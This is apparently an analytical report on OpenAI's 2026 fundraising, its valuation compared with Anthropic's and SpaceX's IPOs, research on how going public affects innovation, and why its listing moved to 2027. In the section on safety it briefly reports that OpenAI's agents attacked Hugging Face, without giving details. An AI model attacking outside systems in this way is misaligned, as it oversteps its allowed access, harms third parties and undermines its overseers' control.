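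The sources disagree about whether the $1.25 trillion valuation includes the new money. HedgeCo.Net, citing the *Financial Times*, calls it post-money. Dina, Ehsan and 杨 call it pre-money, which is more likely to be right. Because the new money is just $20 billion, the price per share differs by only 1.6% between the two versions.

A pre-money valuation of $1.25 trillion is 47% above the March post-money valuation of $852 billion, so the price per share would be up by about that much, or somewhat less if OpenAI has issued shares since March. Investors who committed $11 billion in the autumn accepted this large increase after only seven months.

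### Loans and suppliers' money

OpenAI also depends on other companies' borrowing. Typically, a cloud or data-centre company borrows money to build a site, then rents it to OpenAI for years. The construction cost never appears in OpenAI's cash burn, though the rent later does. According to Stan, this is how OpenAI's planned spending on compute could rise by more than $250 billion between February and July while its projected cash burn fell from about $305 billion in May to $278 billion.

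This kind of finance does not require a listing, but it depends on OpenAI's promise to pay the rent. On 4 December, shares in CoreWeave, which rents computing power to AI companies, fell 12%. Forlini linked the fall to the report on OpenAI's revenue, although bad news about Nvidia had also unsettled investors that day. If lenders start to doubt OpenAI, its partners will pay more to borrow and will probably pass the cost on to OpenAI.

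Some suppliers finance OpenAI more directly by buying its shares. Nvidia sells the chips that OpenAI's data centres use, and Amazon rents it computing power, so both get some of their investment back as sales, which gives them a reason to invest that a pension fund doesn't have. The October talks were similar, since investors from the Emirates were leading the round while OpenAI was negotiating for computing capacity there.

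OpenAI also plans to borrow more in its own name. Dina, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. It could ask for a rating without listing, as many private companies do, but its losses would lower that rating. Borrowing can probably cover only a modest part of OpenAI's cash burn until the company is closer to making a profit.

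### What SpaceX and Anthropic raised

Two companies that spend heavily on computing, rockets or both went public in 2026, and they raised far more on the stock market than private investors offered OpenAI in the autumn.

SpaceX was worth $2.1 trillion at the end of its first day of trading after its $75 billion IPO in June, and about $1.95 trillion by 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). If the number of shares had hardly changed, each was then worth about $150, roughly 11% above the offer price of $135.

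Anthropic's offering on 19 November was larger still, but reports of its size range from $81 billion to $119.5 billion. Most of the difference has a simple explanation:

1. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83, which comes to $81.3 billion.
2. The underwriters had an option to buy up to 15% more shares at the same price. They took all 147 million of them, as a headline on EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) records. That added $12.2 billion.
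3. The sum is $93.5 billion, the figure in The News International's *Anthropic stock drops after IPO as AI trade faces reality check* (2026).

The total in *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026) includes $26 billion that can't have come from these shares at $83. Anthropic presumably raised that money alongside the offering. The *Financial Times* may have counted some of it too, since it reported a total of more than $100 billion. The best figure to compare with other IPOs is $81.3 billion, or $93.5 billion with the extra shares.

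The offer price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, which Faisal notes was well below the $2 trillion first expected. Public investors bought a huge number of shares, but Anthropic had to accept the lower valuation.

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17. They fell 8.5% the next day, in what *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO* (Almazora, 2026) describes as a broad retreat from AI shares. On 24 November they fell to $75.61 before closing at $81.91, below the offer price, according to *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026).

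Anthropic's shares have since recovered. They closed at $91.88 on Friday 4 December, about 11% above the offer price, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026). Forlini's article of the same day puts them 45% above the offer price. This is probably a mistake, because it would mean a price of about $120, which is higher than the opening price on the first day of trading.

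Anthropic's shares rose 11% on 4 December alone, the day the news about OpenAI's revenue came out and Nvidia fell 8%. Investors may have concluded that OpenAI was losing customers to Anthropic, though one day's trading is weak evidence of that. An investor in both companies had already told the *Financial Times*, "The biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI."

### How long each sum would last

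OpenAI's total costs in the third quarter were about $23.5 billion, or $7.8 billion a month, including shares given to staff. $20 billion would cover about two and a half months of these costs. Revenue covers more than 40% of them, so cash burn is a better measure of how long new money lasts. The table uses two rates of cash burn, the $3.75 billion a month that OpenAI expects to average in 2026 and the $5.4 billion a month implied by its forecasts for 2028 to 2030. The last column shows the share of OpenAI that new investors would own if it raised the money at a pre-money valuation of $1.25 trillion.

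| Sum raised | Months at the 2026 rate | Months at the 2028–2030 rate | Share of OpenAI sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $11 billion (secured by early November) | 3 | 2 | 0.9% |
| $20 billion (reduced target) | 5 | 4 | 1.6% |
| $30 billion (September target) | 8 | 6 | 2.3% |
| $81.3 billion (as in Anthropic's IPO) | 22 | 15 | 6.1% |
| $93.5 billion (with the extra shares) | 25 | 17 | 7.0% |
| $122 billion (as in the March round) | 33 | 23 | 8.9% |

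If the $1.25 trillion were post-money, $20 billion would still buy 1.6% of the company and $81.3 billion would buy 6.5%.

Even if fully subscribed, the autumn round would fund OpenAI for four or five months, which fits the remark that the money could delay a listing by a quarter or two. The proceeds of an IPO as large as Anthropic's would last between one and two years.

OpenAI's forecasts also give a rough idea of how much it must raise in total. Its present cash, plus the $11 billion if that isn't already included, would leave it with about $57 billion to $85 billion at the end of 2027. It expects to burn about $193 billion from 2028 through 2030. So it needs roughly $110 billion to $135 billion in outside funding over the next four years, plus whatever it wants to keep in reserve. That is about the size of its March round. The estimate assumes that revenue triples next year and reaches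 $350 billion in 2030. If revenue falls short, OpenAI will have to raise more or spend less.

### Too little money, or too high a price

Several facts suggest that private investors are running out of money for OpenAI, or are at least less willing to give it more. The company used to raise more than it asked for, as Landymore points out, but now has to press existing owners to take part. Cutting the valuation by 11% did not fill the round. The investors who could write the largest cheques had already done so in March, and even a very large fund will hesitate to put much more into a single company whose shares it can't easily sell.

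OpenAI could probably have raised $20 billion in September if it had accepted the $1.2 trillion valuation that investors were offering. It held out for more, and AI shares then fell. By the time OpenAI lowered its asking valuation to $1.25 trillion, investors could compare it with cheaper AI shares, and AI-linked shares dropped sharply on the day of its October deadline.

A month later, investors could also compare OpenAI with Anthropic. An investor in both told the *Financial Times* that "they do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another", but $1.25 trillion for OpenAI is only 17% below Anthropic's valuation at its IPO. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $68 billion at an annual rate, so investors in its IPO paid 22 times revenue. OpenAI's revenue was $40 billion on the same basis, which makes $1.25 trillion 31 times revenue. At Anthropic's IPO multiple, OpenAI would be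 worth about $880 billion, or about $980 billion using Anthropic's share price on 4 December.

This comparison is crude. Anthropic's headline revenue in July was a gross figure and OpenAI's was net, so if their quarterly figures differ in the same way, OpenAI deserves a higher multiple than Anthropic. But Anthropic is close to breaking even and OpenAI is far from it. Still, an investor with plenty of money who believes in OpenAI's future could refuse to pay $1.25 trillion.

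Price therefore seems the better explanation for the trouble in the autumn. OpenAI could have solved it by accepting a lower valuation, at little cost to its existing owners. To raise $20 billion, it has to sell 1.6% of the company at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, 2.0% at $1 trillion, or 2.3% at the March valuation, so the existing owners would give up less than one extra percentage point. OpenAI probably resists because a low price now would become the starting point for the IPO and would reduce the paper value of everyone's shares, including those it gives to staff. A company desperate for cash would have accepted a lower price anyway.

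Listing would not get OpenAI a better price for its shares. Two investors told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI may have to go public at a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless the mood about AI improves. Many of the firms that buy private shares also buy in IPOs, and they can now buy Anthropic instead. A Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026), says that Anthropic's strong first day did not revive enthusiasm for other AI shares.

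The audited accounts in a prospectus could resolve the complaint about unclear figures. But OpenAI can also show audited accounts to private investors, and if the accounts are worse than investors expect, publishing them will lower the share price.

The argument that OpenAI needs the stock market is stronger for the years after 2027. Private investors have supplied more than $100 billion at once only one time, in March, and about nine tenths of it came from three companies, two of which sell to OpenAI. Private investors might do it again, but OpenAI can't count on it, and Amazon has made much of its money conditional on steps such as an IPO. Public investors put almost $170 billion into SpaceX and Anthropic within six months, including the extra Anthropic shares. If OpenAI keeps to its spending plans, a listing is the most dependable way to pay for them.

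OpenAI could also scale back its plans. Cutting its $750 billion in compute commitments by a tenth would save $75 billion, as much as SpaceX raised in its IPO, though some of the saving would go to the partners who finance the data centres. OpenAI would probably grow more slowly, which Altman has said it is ready to do.

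## What studies show about companies that go public

A listing would probably bring OpenAI more money than private investors will, but also the shareholder pressure that Altman has feared since 2023. Economists have looked for signs of that pressure in how listed companies behave, mostly for short-termism, which means giving up some long-term value to make current results look better. Their findings conflict, partly because they measured different things.

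### Bernstein's natural experiment

Comparing a company's research before and after its IPO can mislead. Companies often list soon after a breakthrough, and their research would probably become more ordinary afterwards even if they stayed private. Comparing companies that go public with private companies in general is no better, because most private companies would never try to list.

*Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) compares companies that completed a US IPO with companies that filed for one but withdrew. The two groups might still differ in other ways, since weak companies may be more likely to withdraw, so Bernstein used changes in the Nasdaq index as a roughly random influence on which companies went public. A company is more likely to withdraw if the index falls in the two months after it files, but a two-month swing should otherwise have little to do with the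 quality of the company's research over the next five years.

Bernstein (2011), in a draft of *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, explained the method with three types of company. "Sure things" have the best research prospects and list whatever the market does. "Sensitive" companies list only if the market rises. "Long shots" have the worst prospects and always withdraw. Suppose the three types are equally common, their research quality would be 10, 6 and 2 if they stayed private, and a listing lowers it by 2. (These numbers are invented.)

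| Type of company | If the market rises | If the market falls |
|---|---|---|
| Sure thing | lists, quality 8 | lists, quality 8 |
| Sensitive | lists, quality 4 | withdraws, quality 6 |
| Long shot | withdraws, quality 2 | withdraws, quality 2 |
| Average quality | 4.67 | 5.33 |
| Share that list | two thirds | one third |

Comparing the two columns shows how listing affects research quality. When the market rises, an extra third of the companies list and average quality is 0.67 lower. Those extra companies account for the whole difference, so the effect on each of them is −0.67 divided by one third, or −2. Comparing all the companies that listed with all those that withdrew would wrongly suggest that listing improves research, because the listed ones average 6.67 and the others 3.33.

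The method works only if the market swing affects later research solely through the decision to list. Bernstein could not prove this, but he tested it in two ways. Companies that faced a sharp market fall were much like the others that had filed in the same year. Market swings after a company had listed or withdrawn also did not predict the quality of its research. If market swings reflected something like a change in technological opportunities, these later swings should have predicted it.

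### Less novel patents, and more acquisitions

Bernstein's sample had 1,488 companies that went public and 323 that withdrew their filings. All of them had patents and filed to go public between 1985 and 2003. He measured a patent's novelty by how often later patents cited it, compared with other patents from the same year and field.

Going public made companies' patents about 40% less novel over the next five years but did not change the number of patents. The figure in the draft was 50%. A simple comparison of companies that listed and companies that withdrew their IPOs showed almost no difference in novelty, as one would expect if better companies were more likely to complete their IPOs.

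Inventors were 18% more likely to leave a company that had listed, and those who left had produced more novel patents than those who stayed. The patents of those who stayed became 48% less novel. Listed companies made up for some of this by hiring new inventors and buying other companies. Only 9% had made an acquisition in the three years before the IPO, but 66% made one in the five years after. Among companies that withdrew their IPOs, the share rose from 10% to 24%.

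Bernstein thought managers' fear for their jobs partly explained the drop in novelty, because a conventional project is easier to explain to shareholders than an ambitious one. A chief executive who also chairs the board is harder to fire, so he compared companies by who chaired the board. Novelty fell by 64% where somebody else was chair, but by only about 20% where the chief executive was, and that smaller drop could have been chance. He later said in Business Insider's *Why Growing Companies Often See Their Most Innovative Employees Bolt* that protected chief executives are more likely to take on innovative or risky projects. The evidence for this is thinner than for his main result, because he had board data only for companies that filed to go public from 1996 on.

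Bernstein (2012), in *IPOs and Innovation*, pointed out that listed companies buy technology mostly from private ones, and that inventors who leave listed companies may start their own. More people may also found companies if they expect to be able to list them. Bernstein did not conclude that IPOs are bad for innovation.

Other researchers have found a similar pattern with different measures. *Going Public* (2015), an article in the *Journal of Marketing Research*, found that newly listed companies introduced more innovations but fewer breakthroughs, according to *Want your company to remain innovative?* (2015). More recently, economists applied a version of Bernstein's method to data from 1997 to 2017 on about 3,400 companies in 16 European countries, and found that listing made companies more profitable and led them to expand into more countries. A shift from inventing products to selling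 them would explain both these findings and Bernstein's.

### Cutting investment to please the market

A company can raise this year's profit by investing less. If it buys a $100 million machine that will last ten years, it deducts about $10 million a year from its profits, so delaying the purchase improves its next few earnings reports. It usually deducts research spending immediately, so cutting research raises the current quarter's profit even more per dollar.

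In *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (2014), Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist looked for this behaviour in accounting data from 2001 to 2011. They matched each listed company with a private one in the same industry, where neither had more than twice the other's assets. This gave them 2,595 listed companies and 1,476 private ones.

The private companies invested an average of 6.8% of their total assets in buildings, equipment and other fixed assets each year, while the listed companies invested 3.7%. The private companies' investment also responded about four times as strongly to improvements in sales growth. Companies that listed without raising new money invested less after the IPO than before it. This result separates the effect of changing owners from the effect of new cash.

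Asker and his co-authors tested whether managers of listed companies respond less to investment opportunities because they are lazier or because they want to support the share price. They measured how strongly share prices in each industry reacted to earnings news. Where prices hardly reacted, listed and private companies responded to opportunities in the same way, and the gap between them grew as the reaction got stronger. Managers who cut investment to support the share price would produce this pattern, but laziness would not.

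For *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2004) surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed another 20. They found that 78% would give up economic value to keep earnings smooth. In the published version, Graham and Harvey (2005) went further and wrote that these executives admitted to "sacrificing long-term value". The researchers had expected executives to prefer accounting adjustments and were surprised that they preferred real changes to the business, according to *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business.

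The survey is good evidence that executives feel pressure to hit earnings targets. It is weaker evidence about the effect of a listing, because it has no matching group of private companies. Private companies also have lenders and investors to satisfy, so their executives might have given similar answers. The 78% includes executives who would give up only a little value. The survey also dates from late 2003, soon after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act made accounting tricks riskier for executives, which may have made spending cuts look more attractive.

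### Evidence that a listing pays for research

In *Financial Dependence and Innovation*, Acharya and Xu suspected that the effect of a listing depends on how much a company needs outside money. They compared 2,214 pairs of listed and private US companies, matched by industry and size, from 1994 to 2004. They classed an industry as dependent on outside finance if its companies typically invested more than their cash flow could cover.

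Acharya and Xu found that in industries that depend on external finance, listed companies had about 66% more patents than private ones, and other patents cited theirs more often. They found no significant difference in the remaining industries, and said they did not think listing promotes innovation in general.

The study also compared companies that lost their Nasdaq listing with companies that kept it. Nasdaq can remove a company that falls below certain minimums, such as a share price of $1, and companies just below a minimum should be similar to those just above it. In the dependent industries, delisted companies spent 57% less on research in the third year after delisting than companies that stayed listed, and had about 47% fewer patents. In the other industries, delisting had little effect.

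Acharya and Xu did find signs of short-termism, mainly in industries that needed little outside funding. In those industries, listed companies innovated less than private ones when competition was fierce, and companies followed by more analysts later produced fewer patents. In industries that depended on outside funding, fierce competition made no clear difference and the effect of analysts was smaller. This is the opposite of what one might expect, since a company that needs to sell more shares has more reason to please investors.

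*Investment differences between public and private firms* (Feldman, Kawano and colleagues, 2021) has the best data, a representative sample of all American corporations drawn from US tax returns. It found that listed companies invested about as much in physical assets as similar private ones, but roughly 50% more in research, relative to their assets. Research also made up a larger share of their total investment, by 7.4 percentage points. An earlier version, *The Long and Short of It* (Feldman, Kawano and colleagues, 2018), found that companies devoted more of their investment to research after an IPO and cut research after going private.

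*Do Private Firms Invest Differently than Public Firms?* (Gilje and Taillard, 2016) helps explain how money affects investment. The study examined 74,670 natural gas projects in the United States. When new opportunities appeared, private companies drilled more of the cheap wells. They did not drill more of the expensive ones, and sold those projects to listed companies instead.

### Why the studies disagree

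Some of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. Feldman and her co-authors measured research spending, while Bernstein measured how novel the results were. A company can spend more after its IPO and still choose safer projects, so both could be right.

Bernstein's study and Acharya and Xu's differ on the number of patents. In the draft of Bernstein's study, listed companies also had more patents in a simple comparison, by about 38%. When he used the market swings instead, the advantage was 28% by one statistical method and close to zero by another, and either result could have been chance. So part of the 66% advantage Acharya and Xu found may come from the kind of company that lists, although they used a statistical correction for that. Their delisting test avoids the problem, but the companies in it were small and struggling, and losing a listing may have hurt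 them more than never having had one.

The studies conflict most clearly on physical investment. Asker and his co-authors found that private companies invested nearly twice as much as listed ones, while Feldman's team found no real difference. Differences between their samples probably explain much of the conflict. Asker's team took its private companies from a database of figures that accounting firms supply on their clients. To match them by size, the team had to use mostly very small listed companies, and 71% came from the smallest tenth of the stock market. Feldman's team used tax returns, which cover all companies, so its result is the better guide to companies in general. But Asker's team also found that the gap was larger where share prices reacted more strongly to earnings. That pattern still needs an explanation, and short-termism is the most obvious one.

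The results also depend on which private companies a study uses. Asker and his co-authors cite a survey of the larger private US companies, 83% of which were run by their controlling shareholder. A listing would change such a company greatly. The private companies in Bernstein's study had wanted to list, and about half already answered to outside venture capital investors. He still found a large effect, which makes his study the most convincing evidence that a listing itself changes a company.

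The study can't separate the effects of new owners from those of new money, though. The companies that completed their IPOs got both, and some may have become less inventive because they could now afford to build factories, hire salespeople and buy technology.

Together, the studies suggest that a listing gives companies more money for research and makes their managers more cautious about using it. Which effect is larger depends a lot on how short of money the company was.

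### How well OpenAI fits

Based on Acharya and Xu's evidence, a listing should help OpenAI's research, because the company certainly needs outside finance. But the private companies in their study presumably had much less access to money than OpenAI has had. A listing would help OpenAI's research in the same way only once private investors could no longer fund it.

Size is a bigger difference, because most of the companies in these studies were tiny next to one worth about $1 trillion, and the results may not hold at that scale. Asker and his co-authors found that the largest tenth of listed companies responded to new opportunities more strongly than the private companies did. So their evidence of short-termism does not extend to the companies OpenAI would most resemble.

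OpenAI has also already gone through some of the changes that an IPO usually brings. It has many outside investors, a publicly reported valuation, and staff who have sold shares in tender offers. One of Bernstein's explanations for the departures was that inventors leave once they can cash in their shares. Some of OpenAI's researchers have already had that chance, so a listing might cause fewer departures than in his sample.

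Another doubt is that his method measures the effect on "sensitive" companies, whose decision to list depends on the market. He acknowledged that companies in great need of capital probably list regardless, so he repeated the analysis using only extreme market movements, which sway a larger share of companies, and got similar results. This eases the doubt, but no company in his sample needed nearly as much capital as OpenAI.

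Bernstein's finding about chief executives is the most relevant to OpenAI. He used whether they chaired the board only as a rough sign of their job security. Altman does not chair OpenAI's board, which would put the company in the group where novelty fell by 64%, but his job is fairly secure because the nonprofit controls the board and firing him takes a two-thirds vote. OpenAI therefore probably belongs with the better-protected companies, where the fall was small. This is an extrapolation, since none of these studies looked separately at nonprofit-controlled companies.

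None of these studies tested public benefit corporations, either. Delaware created that legal form in 2013, after the periods covered by Bernstein, by Acharya and Xu, and by Asker and his co-authors. Anthropic is the obvious company to watch, but it has been listed for less than three weeks.

Patents are also a poor measure of what an AI company does. OpenAI's most valuable work goes into trained models and into methods that it mostly keeps secret. It could become much more or less cautious without any visible change in its patents.

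### What the research implies for safety

None of these studies measured safety spending. Feldman's results would be encouraging if safety spending were treated as a kind of research, but research can also include the cost of training a more powerful model. A listed OpenAI could spend 50% more on research and put all of the increase into making its models more capable.

Studies of short-termism test whether managers sacrifice shareholders' long-term returns for the sake of the next few quarters. Altman was worried about a different conflict, over decisions that might reduce shareholders' returns even in the long term but benefit everyone else. A perfectly patient shareholder could object to such a decision. Even proof that listed companies plan decades ahead would therefore not show that their shareholders would accept a costly pause.

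Short-termism could still make matters worse, because managers who care about the next quarter may neglect safety work that would eventually benefit shareholders by preventing an expensive accident or a ban. The survey of financial executives is the most relevant evidence here, though it probably applies more to the timing of launches than to the safety budget. OpenAI's costs are so large that firing a few hundred safety researchers would hardly change a quarter's result, while releasing a major model in June instead of July could change it noticeably.

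If listed companies prefer conventional projects, as Bernstein's results suggest, a listed OpenAI might be less willing to build strange and risky systems, which would be good for safety. But it might also lose interest in ambitious safety research, and the researchers who want to do it might leave.

Better evidence would have to come from the AI companies. Researchers could compare Anthropic before and after its IPO on how long it tested its models, how often it delayed a release, and how much of its computing power went to safety work. Much of that information is confidential, and US securities law does not specifically require a listed company to publish it.

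## Why the listing moved to 2027

Anthropic announced its confidential filing on 1 June 2026, and OpenAI announced its own a week later. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, but OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027. Altman says concerns about AI safety made 2026 a bad time to list. Unnamed sources had given reporters other reasons in June, mainly that OpenAI wanted a higher price and that its losses were growing.

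### How the date changed

Only three of the statements in this table are on the record.

| Date | Expected listing | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | 2027, or perhaps late 2026 | Unnamed sources, on the views of Friar and some advisers |
| January 2026 | Fourth quarter of 2026 | Press report |
| 5 April 2026 | Altman wants the fourth quarter; Friar doubts 2026 | Unnamed sources |
| 8 June 2026 | Undecided; "it may be a while" | OpenAI's statement |
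| June 2026 | "Within the next year" | Altman's message to staff, as reported |
| 25 June 2026 | Probably 2027 | Unnamed sources |
| 19 August 2026 | 2027 or sooner | Friar to staff, through two unnamed people |
| 11 September 2026 | Not 2026 | Altman, in an interview |
| 4 November 2026 | Ready in 2027 | Brockman, at a conference |
| 1 December 2026 | First half of 2027 | Press report |

The move to 2027 partly restored Friar's original date. The late-2026 target became public in January, when *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was hurrying to list before Anthropic. OpenAI had begun informal talks with banks and hired finance executives to prepare, according to Fortune (2026).

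OpenAI's June statement committed it to very little. "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it," the company said of its filing, according to ABC News. It called the timing "a complicated set of tradeoffs" and said the filing gave it the option to list sooner. It did not say which of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company.

Altman also told staff on Slack that OpenAI expected to go public "within the next year", according to *OpenAI's IPO Timeline Shifts*, an article on the minor news site Developments Today. He apparently wrote this in June. If so, a listing in the first half of 2027 would still fall within that year.

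On 25 June, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI was leaning towards listing in 2027. According to Quartz's summary (2026), lawyers and bankers had been preparing for a listing as early as the autumn. OpenAI's advisers then gave Altman a choice between listing in 2027 at $1 trillion and listing sooner at a lower valuation, and he told them he would not consider a lower one. Bloomberg reported the same day that OpenAI was considering a delay because technology shares were volatile, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Weighs Delay of IPO as Tech Stock Volatility Rattles Advisers* (2026). CNBC added that OpenAI had set no date and had held no pre-IPO meetings with investors, according to Dina's *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (2026).

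In August, Friar told staff that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", or sooner if it kept growing fast, Dina reported. She warned them that Anthropic might list as early as September. "That's OK, we are running our own race," she said, according to Gizmodo.

Three weeks later, when asked whether a 2026 listing was ruled out, Altman answered, "I would say not 2026."

Altman had already ruled out a 2026 IPO when EconoTimes reported a date in the first half of 2027 this December. The report's headline used the word "delays", and the article described the date as a shift from an earlier expectation of 2026, but the news narrowed the date without delaying the IPO a second time.

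### The disagreement between Altman and Friar

On 5 April 2026, The Information reported that Altman wanted to list as soon as the fourth quarter, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Leaders At Odds Over IPO Plans*. But Friar had told colleagues earlier in the year that she did not think OpenAI would be ready in 2026.

Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI CFO Doesn't Believe Company Ready For IPO*, quotes The Information's account of the CFO's reasons, which were the amount of procedural and organisational work left to do and the risk in OpenAI's spending commitments. She was not yet sure that OpenAI would need to spend so much on AI servers, or that its revenue, which was growing more slowly, would support the commitments.

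The Information got this from one person who had spoken to Friar. If true, the dispute would be unusual. Paul Kedrosky, an investor and economist, told Zitron that he could not recall another finance chief of a major technology company objecting to its IPO plans.

The same report said that Altman had left Friar out of important financial meetings. *Things are getting weird on OpenAI's leadership team* (Nusca, 2026) adds that since August 2025 Friar had reported to Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, rather than to Altman. Finance chiefs almost always report to the chief executive.

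Later in April, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Friar had warned other leaders that OpenAI might be unable to pay for future computing contracts if revenue grew too slowly. In a joint reply, Altman and Friar called the report "ridiculous" and said they were "totally aligned on buying as much compute as we can", according to The Standard's *OpenAI falls short of revenue and user targets*. The quoted reply does not mention the date of the IPO.

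Friar was more diplomatic in public, but her comments did not contradict the doubts she reportedly expressed in private. "I want us to be ready," she told the Associated Press that month. She said OpenAI was already "acting with the good hygiene of a public company", for instance by measuring its revenue as a listed company would, but she would not give a date for the listing.

Some later articles made the dispute sound more dramatic. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI IPO Delay To 2027?* described Friar as "pushing to delay" the listing, while The Information had reported only that she told some colleagues OpenAI would not be ready. But the reports agree that Altman wanted the earlier date. Rolfes thought the public disagreement was a problem for OpenAI's IPO. He had already given the company 3 out of 10 on one measure of governance, its lowest score.

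### Safety as the reason

Altman had safety problems to deal with in September. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and it had paused some training in August. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, announced he was resigning from Anthropic and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Berkowitz and Phifer (2026) noted in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* that fears of an AI catastrophe had grown in the days before Altman spoke.

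According to Ma, Altman told staff that week that OpenAI was considering slowing its most advanced work. He also suggested to *Fortune* that the leading AI companies might be close to announcing a pact to slow development. He said he was happy to delay the IPO for the sake of safety, because "society needs to contend with these models at each level of capability".

A possible pact would be a good reason to wait, although Altman did not say so explicitly. If OpenAI sold shares based on its growth plans and agreed a month later to slow down, the new shareholders could sue, claiming that it had hidden the negotiations. It could disclose the talks, but the other companies and governments involved might object. The rules on publicity around an offering would also limit what Altman could say about OpenAI's future just when he wanted to discuss it with governments.

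This argument may not have been completely new. Developments Today reported that in the Slack message Altman framed the delay as caution about AI that improves itself. If the report is accurate, he had a safety reason for the delay well before September, but the evidence is thin.

The main problem with his explanation is the order of events. The *Times* reported on 25 June that OpenAI was leaning towards 2027. That was before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack and more than two months before Coxon resigned. The summer's incidents cannot have caused a decision that OpenAI was already close to making.

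OpenAI's fundraising also casts doubt on Altman's explanation. In September the company sought private money at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, about 64% above the March figure. It evidently thought investors could value the company despite the uncertainty about safety. This doesn't contradict Altman outright, since he had spoken only about a public listing.

The day after Altman's interview, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which AI models improve. Anthropic went public about two months later. OpenAI had more to explain, because its agents had attacked Hugging Face, but Anthropic's listing shows that a company could call for a slowdown and still sell shares to the public.

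Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, took the safety fears seriously but wondered whether it was "easier to talk about apocalyptic fears of the future than concerns of the present". Her suspicion is reasonable, because Altman never said what would have to happen before OpenAI could safely list. He told *Fortune* that it would list when the business was ready and when the company was ready for "what the moment is like in society with this technology", conditions that almost any date could satisfy.

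Safety may still explain why Altman ruled out a 2026 listing. Friar had left that possibility open on 19 August, and the alarm over Coxon's resignation came between her statement and Altman's on 11 September. But by that date OpenAI had less than four months left in the year to publish its filing, meet investors and sell the shares, so the listing might have slipped anyway.

### Price as the reason

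In June, Altman reportedly chose to delay the listing rather than accept a lower price than he wanted. Advisers cited SpaceX as the main warning, since its shares had closed at $153 on 25 June, down from a peak of $202 a week earlier. They also doubted that individual investors would buy OpenAI's shares at a $1 trillion valuation while technology stocks were so volatile.

People who bought SpaceX shares at the IPO price of $135 were still ahead after the stock fell, so the fall was a weaker warning than it looked. But OpenAI could not count on a first-week surge like SpaceX's, and shares priced too high in an IPO may fall below that price on the first day.

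Altman's $1 trillion target was ambitious but not absurd. He wanted public investors to pay about 17% more than private investors had paid three months before, in the March round, which valued OpenAI at $852 billion post-money. Quartz compares the target with the round's pre-money valuation of $730 billion, but the post-money figure is the fairer comparison.

He had reason to resist a much lower price, because an IPO that valued OpenAI below $852 billion would have left the March investors with a loss within months.

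Altman's bankers may well have been among those warning him to wait. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were leading the offering, and investment banks generally earn their fees when a deal closes. If they did advise him to wait, their advice is more credible because it went against their short-term interest.

Waiting was costly for SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors. It had paid for its OpenAI stake with a $40 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan meant to last until other money arrives, and that loan falls due in March 2027. SoftBank's shares fell more than 12% the day after the *Times* report. Altman said in September that OpenAI felt no pressure to list, but SoftBank's shareholders had good reason to feel differently.

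No OpenAI executive has said on the record that the company delayed its IPO to get a better price, but a company would be unlikely to admit this, since it would be telling investors that they were not yet willing to pay what it wanted. OpenAI's conduct in the autumn supports the reports that it did, because it again held out for more than private investors were offering and accepted another delay.

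In September, Altman ruled out a 2026 listing even though private investors were offering to value OpenAI at $1.2 trillion, comfortably above his minimum in June. Price alone therefore does not explain the decision. He may have doubted that the public would pay as much as those investors, or he may have raised his target since June. The prospect of private money also made it easier to wait.

Rolfes evidently thought delay was a mistake, since the full title of the PitchBook note calls OpenAI "the IPO that cannot afford to wait". Events have supported that view so far, because investors can now compare OpenAI with a listed Anthropic.

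### Losses, accounts and lawsuits

Friar's doubts about readiness are the earliest evidence for any of the explanations. She reportedly expressed them early in 2026, before the SpaceX IPO, the summer's safety incidents and OpenAI's own filing. According to The Decoder, she was concerned about the reporting requirements of a public company. OpenAI had to do the work to meet those requirements, so waiting would not have been enough by itself.

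The *Times* account cited OpenAI's growing losses as well as the stock market, according to Morningstar's *What Happens if OpenAI Delays Its IPO to 2027?*. By August, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in quarterly revenue and made a small operating profit, while OpenAI's losses had widened sharply. Dina, citing CNBC, reported that investors wanted a clearer view of OpenAI's finances before it listed, and that some were nervous because of a series of executive departures.

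A company can go public while losing money and still find plenty of buyers, as SpaceX did. Large losses mostly lower the price investors will pay, so they would have delayed OpenAI's IPO mainly because Altman refused to accept a lower price.

Anthropic took less than six months from announcing its filing to its first day of trading, so a company that filed on 8 June could have listed in 2026 if everything was in order. OpenAI had audited accounts for 2025. US rules give a newly listed company until its second annual report to complete the formal assessment of its internal financial controls, so Friar did not need to finish every part of the preparation before the IPO.

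A listed company needs forecasts it can defend, and in September OpenAI cut its forecast of annualized revenue by nearly $20 billion. If a newly listed company cut a public forecast by that much, its shares would probably plunge and shareholders would probably sue. The cut came after the June reports, so it did not cause the original delay, but it does suggest that Friar was right about 2026.

Brockman's remark in November that OpenAI would be ready in 2027 fits this explanation better than the others, because he was talking about the company's own preparation. Friar had reportedly doubted the company's readiness.

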